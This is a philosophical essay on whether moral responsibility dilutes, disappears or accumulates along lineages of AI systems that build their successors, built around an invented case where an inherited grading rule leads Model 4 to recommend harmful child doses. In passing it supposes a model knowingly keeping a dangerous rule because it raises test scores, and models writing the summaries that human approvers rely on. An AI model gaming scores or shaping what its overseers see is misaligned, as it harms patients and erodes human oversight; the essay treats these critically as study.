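# Moral responsibility across generations of AI systems built by AI systems

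## The question and the terms it needs

A person is morally responsible for an act or its outcome when others may properly praise them, blame them or call them to account for it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to help make new AI systems, which can then help to make others. A harm done by the latest system may therefore originate in work that another AI system did several steps earlier. Here, a lineage is a series of AI systems in which each did a substantial part of the work of making the next, and a system's generation is its place in that series. The question is whether responsibility for the harm diminishes along a lineage, disappears, or accumulates as more builders take part.

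In an invented case, a company trains Model 1, then has it write much of the text from which Model 2 learns, as well as Model 2's grading rule, the instructions a computer uses to score its practice answers during training. Model 2 does the same for Model 3, and Model 3 for Model 4. Before each training run, staff at the company read and approve a summary that gives the aims, the cost and some test scores, but not the grading rule. A hospital adopts Model 4 to advise on prescriptions, and Model 4 recommends harmful doses for children. Investigators trace the fault to the rule that Model 1 wrote, which scored an answer naming one definite dose above an answer asking for the patient's weight. Model 2 learned to answer this way in training and wrote the same preference into its rule for Model 3, and Model 3 did the same for Model 4.

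The originators are the people and the company that built Model 1 and started the lineage. A builder is any system or person that makes another system, and the system it makes is its successor.

### How one model helps to make another

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, contrasts this with ordinary programming, in which a programmer supplies data and a procedure and the computer produces a result. In machine learning, people supply data and a goal, and the computer works out the procedure. Much of the work is therefore preparing the data and the goal and checking the finished model, and an AI system can take over a good deal of it.

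An AI system can write example questions and answers, label documents and throw out bad ones, and the successor then learns from what remains. It can write the training code. It can run experiments by training small trial versions under different settings and keeping the settings that worked best. It can also grade the many answers the successor produces during training, and the training process then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In one common method the scores come from human judgements of which answers are better, but a model can supply them too. Finally, an AI system can carry out the evaluation, the tests on the finished model that people consult before they release it.

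Grading changes the successor, so an error in a grading rule becomes part of the next model. An error in an evaluation misleads people about a model they already have, but doesn't change the model. The two errors could easily have combined in the hospital case. If the tests had also rewarded definite doses, Model 2 would have scored well because of its fault.

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, describes the repeated version in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*. People ask an AI to create a better AI, its "child", and then ask the child to create its own child. They might also ask each new system to refine the definition of "better". After a few generations, the descendants could differ a good deal from the first system, though Zittrain adds that this also shows how hard it is to get such a process going. The hospital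 case doesn't require such an ambitious process, and people still start and approve every run. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, mentions in passing that AI systems that design other AI systems already exist.

Very few writers on responsibility have considered such a chain. Hilbert gives it a sentence or two in an article about American courts. He holds that every machine learning system begins with a goal that some human chose. When another model generates the training signal, he writes, the chain of human intention "might deepen" but does not break. In his view, it would break only if a system replaced its goals with ones that nobody could trace to earlier human input, and no existing system can do this.

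That standard is easy to meet. Even Zittrain's lineage would meet it, since each model revises the meaning of "better" because somebody asked it to. The originators in the hospital case asked for a grading rule, so the chain does begin with their intention. Whether they could have foreseen or corrected this particular rule is a separate question. Hilbert would presumably agree, because he grades each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and by what it could foresee.

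### Blameworthiness, answerability and liability

The investigators have established what caused the overdoses, but something can be causally responsible for harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person may not be to blame for the explosion.

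Blameworthiness means deserving blame. It normally requires that the person did something wrong and has no good excuse.

Answerability means owing an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener says that a person is answerable when others can intelligibly ask them for the reasons behind their conduct. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who has taken every care but runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver. But if he called the death bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents, and Kiener concludes that they have a right to hear from him what happened and what care he took.

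Kiener admits that this argument does not settle the matter, and others in the field reject its conclusion. David Shoemaker thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made. A reader who agrees with Shoemaker will consider fewer people answerable in the hospital case than Kiener would.

Someone can also owe an explanation without being able to give one. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a doctor who relies on an AI system and cannot explain her own diagnosis to her patient. The prescribing doctors in the hospital case are in much the same position. Kiener's standard is easier to meet, because an honest account of the care taken, or an apology, can count as an answer.

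Liability means legally owing compensation or a penalty. Under strict liability, a party owes these even if it was not at fault. Kiener distinguishes strict liability from his own view, in which a person who is answerable can avoid blame by proving that they took due care. The same proof does not remove strict liability.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually hold that a person must meet two conditions to deserve praise or blame. The control condition is that the person had adequate control over what they did, and the knowledge condition is that they were aware of the right things or should have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents these conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

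John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of control. On their view, a person has the control that moral responsibility requires when the process that produced the action is the person's own and responds to reasons, including moral ones. Someone acting under hypnosis lacks this control, because they would have done the same thing whatever the reasons against it.

The difficulty with machines is timing, since nobody at the company had control over Model 4 when it recommended a dose. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that this need not excuse anyone. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the wheel when he crashed, yet few people would excuse him. His responsibility goes back to his decision to drive, when he had both control and knowledge.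 Philosophers call this tracing. In the hospital case, responsibility can be traced back to several decisions, since staff approved each run and could have refused.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse unless he is to blame for his ignorance, perhaps because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or walked past a sign explaining what the button did. Approving a training run from a summary, when the full grading rule is on file, looks much like throwing away the booklet. Some philosophers would still excuse the approvers unless they knew at the time that not reading the rule was wrong.

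Writers also disagree about how specific the awareness must be. Some hold that John must have believed that Mary might suffer this kind of injury. Others think it enough that he believed somebody might get hurt, and many require only that a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In the hospital case, the approvers probably fail the condition if they had to foresee overdoses in children, but probably meet it if they only had to foresee that an unread rule might lead to harm somewhere.

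### Three candidate answers

Suppose the company had stopped at Model 2, and Model 2 had gone into the hospital and done the same harm. If we then add Models 3 and 4 but keep everything the originators did and knew the same, what happens to their responsibility?

Responsibility is diluted if the originators' share falls with each added generation. It accumulates if the originators keep all they had and each new party that meets the conditions adds responsibility of its own. It disappears if, past some length, nobody meets the conditions. Dilution alone need not lead to disappearance, because shares that halve at every step never reach zero, and disappearance could happen even in a lineage of two. When responsibility disappears, it leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

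The comparison needs to hold knowledge fixed because, in practice, originators may well foresee less about a fourth generation than about a second, and their blame may shrink for that reason. The number of generations would then matter only through its effect on foresight, and better foresight would restore the blame.

A test for whether responsibility has disappeared must also distinguish cases where nobody is responsible from cases where we cannot find out who is. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had made mistakes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a problem of many hands, in which several people were responsible but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further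 and argues that the responsibility gaps attributed to AI are either problems of many hands or matters of collective agents' responsibility, which would make the disappearance of responsibility much rarer than it looks.

The answers conflict only when they concern the same sense of responsibility. Liability, for example, can be diluted by adding defendants. If a court awards the families $900,000 and divides it equally, three defendants pay $300,000 each, and six pay $150,000 each. Liability is not diluted where the law makes each defendant liable for the whole sum, which Hilbert notes it can do when nobody can separate their contributions.

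Blameworthiness could disappear in the same case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe networks of designers, regulators and users in which each person has a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted or avoided the outcome. But blameworthiness could equally accumulate. Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If the originators and the approvers were both careless, neither group's carelessness excuses the other.

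Answerability is the kind of responsibility most likely to accumulate. Kiener holds that a person either owes an answer or does not, and that a small contribution is enough to owe one. How strongly they are bound to answer may vary with the contribution. His example is a self-driving vehicle and its engineers, testers, regulators and users, who are all human and all concerned with one machine. Applying his account to a lineage of models also requires assuming that a person who acts through several generations still contributes to the harm, and that the duty to guard against it extends that far.

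So the families might receive a divided payment, find nobody to blame, and still be owed explanations by a dozen people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous AI agents responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". This could happen even where answerability accumulates, because each of the dozen people who owe an answer can wait for somebody else to give one.

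### Who could be responsible

The originators decided that Model 1 should write the grading rule, and they could have had a person write or check it. They knew nothing about the hospital. The approvers, who may be different people hired years later, could have stopped each run. They had not read the rule, and that was at least partly their own doing or that of whoever designed the approval process.

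The hospital knew that some of its patients were children, and it chose to use Model 4 on them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names the user as the most obvious culprit in cases like this, because users know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen. A wrong dose for a child is surely one of them. But a hospital cannot inspect a rule written three generations back. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which no single party has all the information, because developers know a model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users know the use but may not know the limitations.

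The remaining candidates for responsibility are the models themselves, including the intermediate Models 2 and 3, which took over a bad preference and passed it on. Philosophers dispute whether any AI system can be a responsible agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides their positions into accommodating views, on which a system with sufficiently complex organisation could in principle qualify, and sceptical views, on which current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. It argues that capacities matter less than whether people give the system a standing in their moral practices.

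The sceptics have different grounds. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that systems of the kind behind current chatbots are not proper subjects of moral responsibility, which stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* makes the stronger claim that robots cannot have the relevant autonomy because they are products of engineering. If that is right, no later generation will qualify, however capable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blame has no point unless it can affect its target physically or mentally, and that current machines cannot feel anything. The chapter leaves open whether future machines might.

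Many philosophers also require moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, whose upbringing left him unable to see that his cruelty is wrong. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. A reader who grants that Model 3 is an agent might still say something similar about it, because its preferences were formed by another model's.

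Companies raise a related problem. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing where some engineers and quality inspectors are AIs, and doubts that people can simply blame such a group as they would a human one. The company in the hospital case, which leaves the grading rules to its models, is already partway to being such a group.

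Because the dispute is unresolved, each candidate answer needs checking under both assumptions. If no AI system can be responsible, a new generation adds a responsible party only where it brings in another person, such as a new approver. A fully automated generation would then put more distance between the originators and the harm without adding anyone to share the blame or answer for the harm, and accumulation would stop. If some AI systems can be responsible, every generation may add a responsible party. Model 2's decision to keep the bad preference might then also count as an intervening act, a later agent's free and informed choice that is said to cut off the responsibility of earlier agents.

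## The responsibility-gap argument applied to a chain

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that responsibility can disappear. He argued that it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for what some learning machines do, because nobody has enough control over them. His argument is about single machines, but he also discussed programs that write programs, so it extends fairly naturally to lineages of AI systems.

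### The argument for one machine

Matthias begins with the control condition, in which he includes knowledge. He holds that a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, it is usually clear who has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and, with it, responsibility. Matthias thinks even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down their house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

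A learning machine upsets this division because it changes its own rules during use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what rules it will end up with, so no manual can describe them. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible for what the machine does. He also thinks that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work, and so must face the responsibility gap.

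One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle exploring Mars. In the simplest version, a technician on Earth steers it by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias considers nobody responsible, and this does not trouble him, since people treat such losses as accidents and share the cost. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the hard ones. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had learned after landing.

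Nobody is responsible in either version, but a responsibility gap also requires that somebody should be. As Kiener points out, this is why nobody complains of a gap over the movements of the planets. The hospital case clearly meets this requirement, because the families have good reason to want someone to answer for the overdoses.

In another of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower learn from traffic. One leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the main one in the hospital case.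 The families can complain that the originators let Model 1 write a grading rule without making sure that anyone would read it. The company had full control over that decision, even if it lacked control later.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but his premises don't support his conclusion for all legal liability. Strict liability doesn't depend on control, so a loss of control cannot remove it.

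### From coder to creator

Matthias ranks programming techniques by how much control they leave the programmer. In conventional programming, a person writes every statement, so every error is the programmer's own, and somebody can find and fix it. The next category is symbolic systems, such as a program that diagnoses motor faults from written rules. The programmer no longer decides the order in which the computer applies the rules, but can still read and correct them.

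Neural networks, the kind of system behind current language models, contain no such list. They store what they learn in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so people test them to find out what they will do. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, makes even testing less reliable, because the systems Matthias has in mind keep learning while in use and may have changed since their last test. They will also make errors as part of learning.

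Matthias places genetic programming further along this progression. A genetic algorithm imitates evolution. To find a way through a maze, for example, it generates many random sequences of left and right turns, discards those that keep hitting walls, and combines the better ones into new sequences. The designer still decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, the program itself evolves, which puts "an additional layer of machine-generated code" between programmers and their product. Matthias writes that the programmer has now turned from a coder into a creator of "software organisms". Autonomous agents, the next step, also operate out of their creator's sight.

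The grading rule in the hospital case does not belong at the far end of this ranking, even though a lineage seems to continue the ranking by adding one machine-made layer on top of another. The rule is a set of written instructions that staff could have read and corrected, as they could with a symbolic system. Matthias's creator loses control because she does not know the code and cannot check it for errors. The approvers did not know the rule either, but they could have checked it. It matters more that people could read the rule than that a machine wrote it. The case would be closer to Matthias's if Model 1 had scored the answers itself, because the preference for definite doses would then lie somewhere in Model 1's weights.

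The company did give up having a person compare the possible kinds of error. A contrasting case is Matthias's example of a system that looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and took less care to prevent false alarms. Matthias excuses the programmer, provided that users know the system's limits, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error. Model 1's rule also made one kind of error more likely than another, but it was the more dangerous kind, and no person had compared the two.

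### One generation at a time

Suppose that Model 1 had gone straight into the hospital. People chose its training data and grading rule and decided when its training was finished. But they could not interpret its weights, so on Matthias's argument there could already be a responsibility gap. With Model 2, the company hands over much of the training text and the whole grading rule to Model 1. The company still sets the aim, approves the training run and can withdraw the finished model. With Model 3, it hands over the same things to Model 2, whose own preferences came from a grading rule that no person had read. It does the same with Model 4, which Model 3 builds.

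Matthias's text supports two accounts of how responsibility is lost along a chain of models. He says that nobody has "enough control" over a learning machine, which suggests that responsibility requires some minimum level of control. If people's control over Model 1 is already below that minimum, the gap opens fully at Model 1 and later generations add nothing, because no responsibility remains. But he also calls the programmer's loss of control gradual, and he thinks that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility". On that reading, each handover could remove some of the remaining control, so responsibility would decrease along the lineage and might eventually disappear.

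The threshold reading implies that the originators are no more responsible for a model whose grading rule they wrote and checked than for one whose rule they never saw. That is hard to accept, and it makes Matthias's own ranking pointless, since every technique from neural networks onwards would rank the same.

The gradual reading is more plausible, but it doesn't follow that control falls with every generation. How much control the company loses depends on what it hands over. The large loss comes with Model 2, when a model takes over the text and the rule. Models 3 and 4 are built under the same arrangement, and staff can read the rule or refuse the run as before. Control would keep falling if the company handed over something new with each generation. For example, Model 2 might write the tests for Model 3, and Model 3 might write the summary that staff read before they approve Model 4.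 Staff approval would then give the company very little control.

The lineage even has one advantage over the elevator, which never stops learning long enough for anyone to check it. Training runs end, so the company can test Model 2 for as long as it likes before letting it build anything.

One kind of control could still weaken with distance, because the originators can influence Model 4 only through what the earlier models pass on. If each handover had a 90 per cent chance of preserving an instruction, the instruction would survive all three handovers about 73 per cent of the time. The originators would therefore have less control over Model 4 than over Model 2.

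This does not help the originators in the hospital case, because the bad preference survived there. If they had corrected the first rule, Model 2 would not have learned the preference, and the investigators found no other source for it. The originators had as much control over this fault as they would have had if the lineage had stopped at Model 2, although they may have found it harder to foresee where the fault would lead. The approvers had three chances to catch it, compared with one in a lineage of two. The originators would have a better excuse if Model 2 had replaced the preference it inherited with a worse one of its own, because they might then call its choice an intervening act.

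### Which gaps widen

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias treated several problems as one, and distinguish four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their conduct to one another, as with the doctor who could not explain her diagnosis. A public accountability gap is a similar failure in public institutions, which owe explanations to citizens. An active responsibility gap can exist before any harm, when the people who make and use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or cannot fulfil it. These gaps would behave quite differently along a lineage.

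The culpability gap need not widen. Staff who carelessly approve the run for Model 4 are as much to blame as those who carelessly approve the run for Model 2. The gap would widen if the company stopped asking anyone to approve the runs, or if nobody could reasonably foresee what a distant generation might do.

The moral accountability gap widens sharply at Model 2 and slowly after that. If a person had written the grading rule, the families could ask that person why it gave higher scores to definite doses. But Model 1 wrote it, so nobody at the company had a reason for it to give them. Later generations make the fault's history longer, but investigators with the files can still trace it.

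Whether the public accountability gap widens depends on those files. A public hospital would have to account for a tool whose history is in a company's private records, and each generation adds more history that the hospital would need to see. A regulator who examined only Model 4 might find the fault but would not learn where it came from.

The active responsibility gap seems the most likely to grow with each generation. Once Models 2 and 3 have scored well in their tests, an approver has less reason to read the grading rule for Model 4 and may assume that somebody read the earlier ones. The originators may have moved to other jobs. This is a guess about how people would behave. If it is right, a wider gap in active responsibility can, oddly, leave more people culpable after the harm, because people are usually to blame for neglecting a duty they could have fulfilled.

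Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a new technical tool or law could close the gaps by itself. They want designers to give people "meaningful human control", which means fitting the whole arrangement of people and machines to the relevant human reasons and abilities. A tool that showed the doctor which parts of a patient's record led to a dose would help her explain her prescription, but it would not make anyone at the company read the grading rule.

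### Whether there is a gap at all

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* describes some philosophers who accept the gap and worry about it, some who accept it without worrying, and others who doubt that it exists. Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, thinks a gap could come about, but only if people chose to have one. They would have to accept machines that nobody understands or controls, and separately decide to accept that nobody answers for those machines. Societies already hold some manufacturers liable without fault, and the public expects engineers to account for what they design. Johnson sees accountability as a relationship in which one party owes explanations to another, on terms that people work out among themselves.

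This reply still works after three generations, because the company decided to build each new model and the hospital decided to use one. Before it built Model 1, the company could also have promised to answer for every model descended from it, and that promise would still bind it at Model 4. The reply is weaker where models build their successors without human approval. Johnson relies on developers, regulators, users and the public to negotiate over a technology while it takes shape. If models do the developing, people have to negotiate either before development starts, when they know least about what it will produce, or once the last model is ready for sale.

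Johnson shows that a society can make somebody answer for Model 4, but it is less clear that this person would deserve blame. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze objects to legal and professional schemes because they determine who will pay or face discipline without explaining why it should be that person.

Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. According to *Uncovering the gap*, his strategy is to argue that responsibility is a richer and more dynamic concept than Matthias's argument allows. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, similarly trace the dispute to an older one about what place reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, have in a theory of responsibility. If they are right, a long lineage raises no new question of principle. Someone who thinks it fitting to resent a careless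 originator after one generation should think the same after three, if the carelessness was the same.

That leaves the practical question of what people should direct their resentment at. *Uncovering the gap* grants that AI has brought new objects of responsibility, namely large databases and the criteria developers use in training. In the hospital case, the builder models produced both. A reader who agrees with Tigard must therefore still ask who was responsible for the grading rule.

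Peter Königs has asked what would be so bad about a responsibility gap, and Kiener cites him for the view that it may not be a problem at all. That view is easiest to accept for an isolated accident like the loss of the Mars vehicle. But a fault near the start of a lineage can reach every later model and every hospital that uses one. Johnson also argues, on practical grounds, that keeping people responsible puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe. If nobody had to answer for inherited faults, a company would have less reason to look for them.

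In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher welcomes some gaps because machines could relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. This may apply to some lineages. But asking for a child's weight before recommending a dose involves no tragic choice, and the company would have lost very little by requiring it.

### Owing a response without deserving blame

Goetze argues that the makers of a machine must take responsibility for the harm it does even if none of them is to blame. He compares them to parents whose young child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but people expect them, and not someone at the next table, to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Goetze calls the parents' position moral entanglement. Their past choices have shaped the child so much that nobody can say exactly where their agency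 ends and the child's begins.

Developers are entangled with their machines in a similar way, he argues, even when a machine learns its own procedure. People still choose the training data, create the reward function (the grading rule in the hospital case) and judge when the training is complete. The originators did these jobs for Model 1, so they are entangled with whatever it did, including writing the first grading rule. Other models did most of these jobs for Model 4.

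It is hard to say whether the added distance weakens the originators' entanglement. Entanglement comes from uncertainty about where a person's agency ends, and putting two more models between the originators and the harm hardly makes that boundary clearer. Goetze adds that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to who someone is. An engineer who left after Model 1 might then have only a weak reason to respond, while people whose careers depend on the lineage would have a strong one.

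Part of Goetze's account does not depend on training choices. An employee of a company that damages the environment may have reason to apologise or explain, even if they had no direct role in the damage. Goetze also argues that computing professionals should take responsibility because they are best placed to correct a faulty system. Both points apply to the staff who work at the company when the overdoses are discovered, whichever model wrote the rule. The duty to respond therefore remains after three generations, but much of it passes from the originators to the people now in charge.

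Kiener's view gives a stronger basis for holding the originators responsible, because it requires only a contribution to the harm and a prior obligation to guard against it. The originators contributed, however many models came in between, because their decision led to the first rule, and without that rule the preference would not have reached Model 4. Kiener also assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks normally associated with what they are doing. A company that has models build other models runs an obvious risk of passing on faults, so the originators probably had a duty to guard against that, even if they never thought about hospitals.

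He does not, however, hold people answerable for a harm that their work would have caused only if another cause had failed. Suppose a second team had written an equally bad grading rule for Model 4, for use if Model 3 failed to produce one. Model 3 did produce one, so the team's rule was never used. The team may deserve criticism for its work, but it does not have to answer to the families for the overdoses.

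Kiener's reply becomes harder to use as the lineage grows. He recognises that when a great many people are answerable, nobody can call on all of them, and that picking a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Each generation with its own testers and approvers makes this problem worse. He suggests that somebody can voluntarily take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them answerable and removes the injustice of choosing them. A company could do this in advance for a whole lineage, much as in the promise that would satisfy Johnson.

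Critics may say that a gap in blame would remain. Kiener replies that people would have little need for blame once they had a fair practice of answering to one another, except where the answers revealed a fault. In the hospital case the answers would reveal a fault, because staff approved three runs without reading the rule.

### The last human decision

In *The Start Button Problem*, Vincenzo Calderonio (2025) replies more directly that people never lost control. He imagines an automated car factory that runs only when a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the design and finish the car anyway. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything. They carried out a program that allowed for such changes, and only because the person pressed the button. He reasons the same way about a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon that then kills the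 wrong person. The commander had a choice and could foresee that the weapon might make mistakes.

Calderonio is not consistent about how much this proves. He says that it may be too much to hold the person in the altered car example entirely responsible, but he later concludes that whoever presses the button assumes full responsibility for the result. Pressing the button also seems to matter less to the argument than he suggests. The overdoses would not have happened if nobody had supplied the company with electricity, but the supplier is not responsible for them. The commander differs from the supplier mainly in knowing what the machine was for and what could go wrong.

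Adding machine generations makes no difference to this argument. If Model 1 starts the training of Model 2 by itself, it is still executing a program, and responsibility goes back to the person who started Model 1. This is the clearest case against dilution in any of the replies, but it holds only if no human makes a later decision. In the hospital case, staff approved each run, the hospital adopted Model 4, and a doctor asked it for a dose.

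Calderonio attaches responsibility to "the last relevant will" that contributed to the harm. Taken literally, this would be the doctor's will, although the doctor knew less about the grading rule than anyone at the company. Calderonio could answer that the doctor's decision was not the relevant one, but he gives no test of relevance. For the company, the argument also has the strange result that the originators would bear more responsibility in a lineage that nobody supervised than in one with careful checks, because each human approval puts another decision between them and the harm. That may be fair if they chose to do without supervision, but it is less fair if the checks were a formality.

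Calderonio rejects the comparison between AI systems and children, who eventually leave their parents' control, because an AI system always needs somebody to give it an input. Model 4 does need an input, but the hospital provides it, and the originators may no longer have any say in how people use the model. Calderonio ends with a case he does not claim to resolve, in which a person starts a very long process, knowing that its results are unpredictable, and the harm appears years later. He is inclined to hold that person responsible, but he admits that the case does not fit the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

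## Whether a later builder cuts off an earlier one's responsibility

In Calderonio's last case, nobody acts between the person who starts the process and the harm, but in a lineage, Model 2 comes between the originators and the overdoses. If Model 2 is an agent, the originators may argue that its conduct relieves them of responsibility. Lawyers have long made this argument about people who come between a defendant and an injury.

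### The free, deliberate and informed act

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the argument its standard form in 1959. On their account, a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves an earlier person of criminal responsibility for the result, provided that the later person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal cases, traces the doctrine to the older philosophical idea that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be somebody else's doing.

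The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on the doctrine in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The judges held that Kennedy did not cause the death, because the man was an informed adult of sound mind who chose to inject himself. Critics question whether an addict who craves his next dose is a good example of someone choosing freely.

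In *R v Field*, the victim's own later act did not relieve the defendant of responsibility. Field convinced a man that he cared for him, knowing that the man had named him in his will. For months he secretly gave the man drugs to make him think he was losing his mind, hoping that the man would kill himself. When this failed, Field encouraged him to drink a lot of whisky, which killed him in combination with a sedative. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that the man's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know that Field wanted the drink to kill him.

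*Novus Actus and Beyond* accepts the result but not the reasoning, since the man knew he was drinking whisky. It prefers a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought one person could cause another's voluntary act. For Feinberg, the more predictable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the connection with what provoked it. He also thought that an act mostly reflects the character of the person who acted if a slight prompt was enough, but belongs to both people if it took a great deal of provocation. Field had spent months giving the man reasons to seek escape in drink, so the drinking was partly Field's doing.

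### Model 2 as the later agent

If Model 2 is not a responsible agent, its conduct would not relieve the originators of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions that an intervening human act must meet in Anglo-American law to relieve an earlier actor. One is that the person intervening is a responsible agent, which excludes the very young, the insane and the very drunk. If a man gives a four-year-old a box of matches and the child burns down a barn, the child's decision does not relieve the man. The originators could still argue that they had no way of foreseeing the harm.

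If Model 2 is a responsible agent, its conduct may relieve the originators of responsibility for the overdoses, but only by making Model 2 responsible for them.

Responsibility may not even have moved, because Model 2 would fail at least two of the encyclopedia's other conditions. An intervening actor must act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied, and Model 2 got its preference for definite doses from the company's training. The rule was presumably made for things like bribes, but training shapes a motive far more thoroughly than a bribe does. The actor must also be highly culpable, which usually requires intent to harm and sometimes only recklessness, but negligence is not enough. Nothing in the hospital case suggests that Model 2 intended to hurt children or knew that its rule might hurt them.

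Feinberg's test leads to the same conclusion. When a training rule rewards a model for giving definite doses, and the model then writes a rule that also rewards them, its conduct is about as expectable as conduct can be, at least to anyone who has read the first rule.

The originators would have a better argument if Model 2 had understood the danger to children and kept the rule anyway because it raised test scores. Even then, they might still be responsible. In one English case, a gunman used a girl as a shield, and a police officer who fired at him killed her. The shot was voluntary and careless enough to create civil liability for negligence, yet it did not relieve the gunman of responsibility. The case is a problem for Hart and Honoré, because the officer's act seems free, deliberate and informed. It also shows that responsibility can accumulate, since the officer's fault did not reduce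 the gunman's.

The approvers are stronger candidates than any model for cutting off the originators' responsibility, because they are certainly responsible agents. But they had not read the grading rule, so their approval was uninformed and at most negligent. This helps to keep the originators responsible. If an approver had read the rule, seen that it endangered children and let the run go ahead to save time, the originators could more plausibly claim that they were no longer responsible for the harm.

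### Free enough to intervene but not fit to be blamed

Responsibility could still disappear if Model 2 were free enough to relieve the originators of blame but could not fairly be blamed itself. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes current systems in somewhat similar terms, as having enough agency to cause serious harm without human intervention but not enough to be responsible for it. Susan Wolf's JoJo, the dictator's son, may be a human example, because he acts deliberately but it may be unfair to blame him.

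Whether such an agent can relieve anyone of responsibility depends on why a later actor's free act does so. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended the doctrine, wrote that the later actor replaces the earlier one "as the responsible actor". If so, an agent that cannot be responsible cannot replace anyone. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, describes tracing an injury back through its causes until one of them absorbs the responsibility. Abrams argues that this absorption, rather than the remoteness of the cause, breaks the causal chain. Investigators who traced the overdoses back this way would continue past any model that could not absorb responsibility until they reached a person.

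The other explanation relies on control. If Model 2's will governed what it did, and an act can have only one author, then the originators are not its authors, even if no one can blame Model 2, which would create a responsibility gap. But the four-year-old also struck the match by his own will, and the man who gave him the box is still responsible. A defender of this view would have to explain why Model 2 is different. It may reason better than a child, but if it cannot grasp why the harm matters, it lacks the same understanding the child lacks, which is why we hold the adult responsible instead of the child.

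Courts sometimes hold that a blameless person's act breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Latif*, a British customs officer carried a smuggler's drugs into the country, and the House of Lords did not treat the import as the smuggler's own act. But the officer was blameless because he had a good reason for what he did, and he would have been open to blame if his reason had been bad. The case therefore does not show that an agent who could never be blameworthy can relieve someone else of responsibility.

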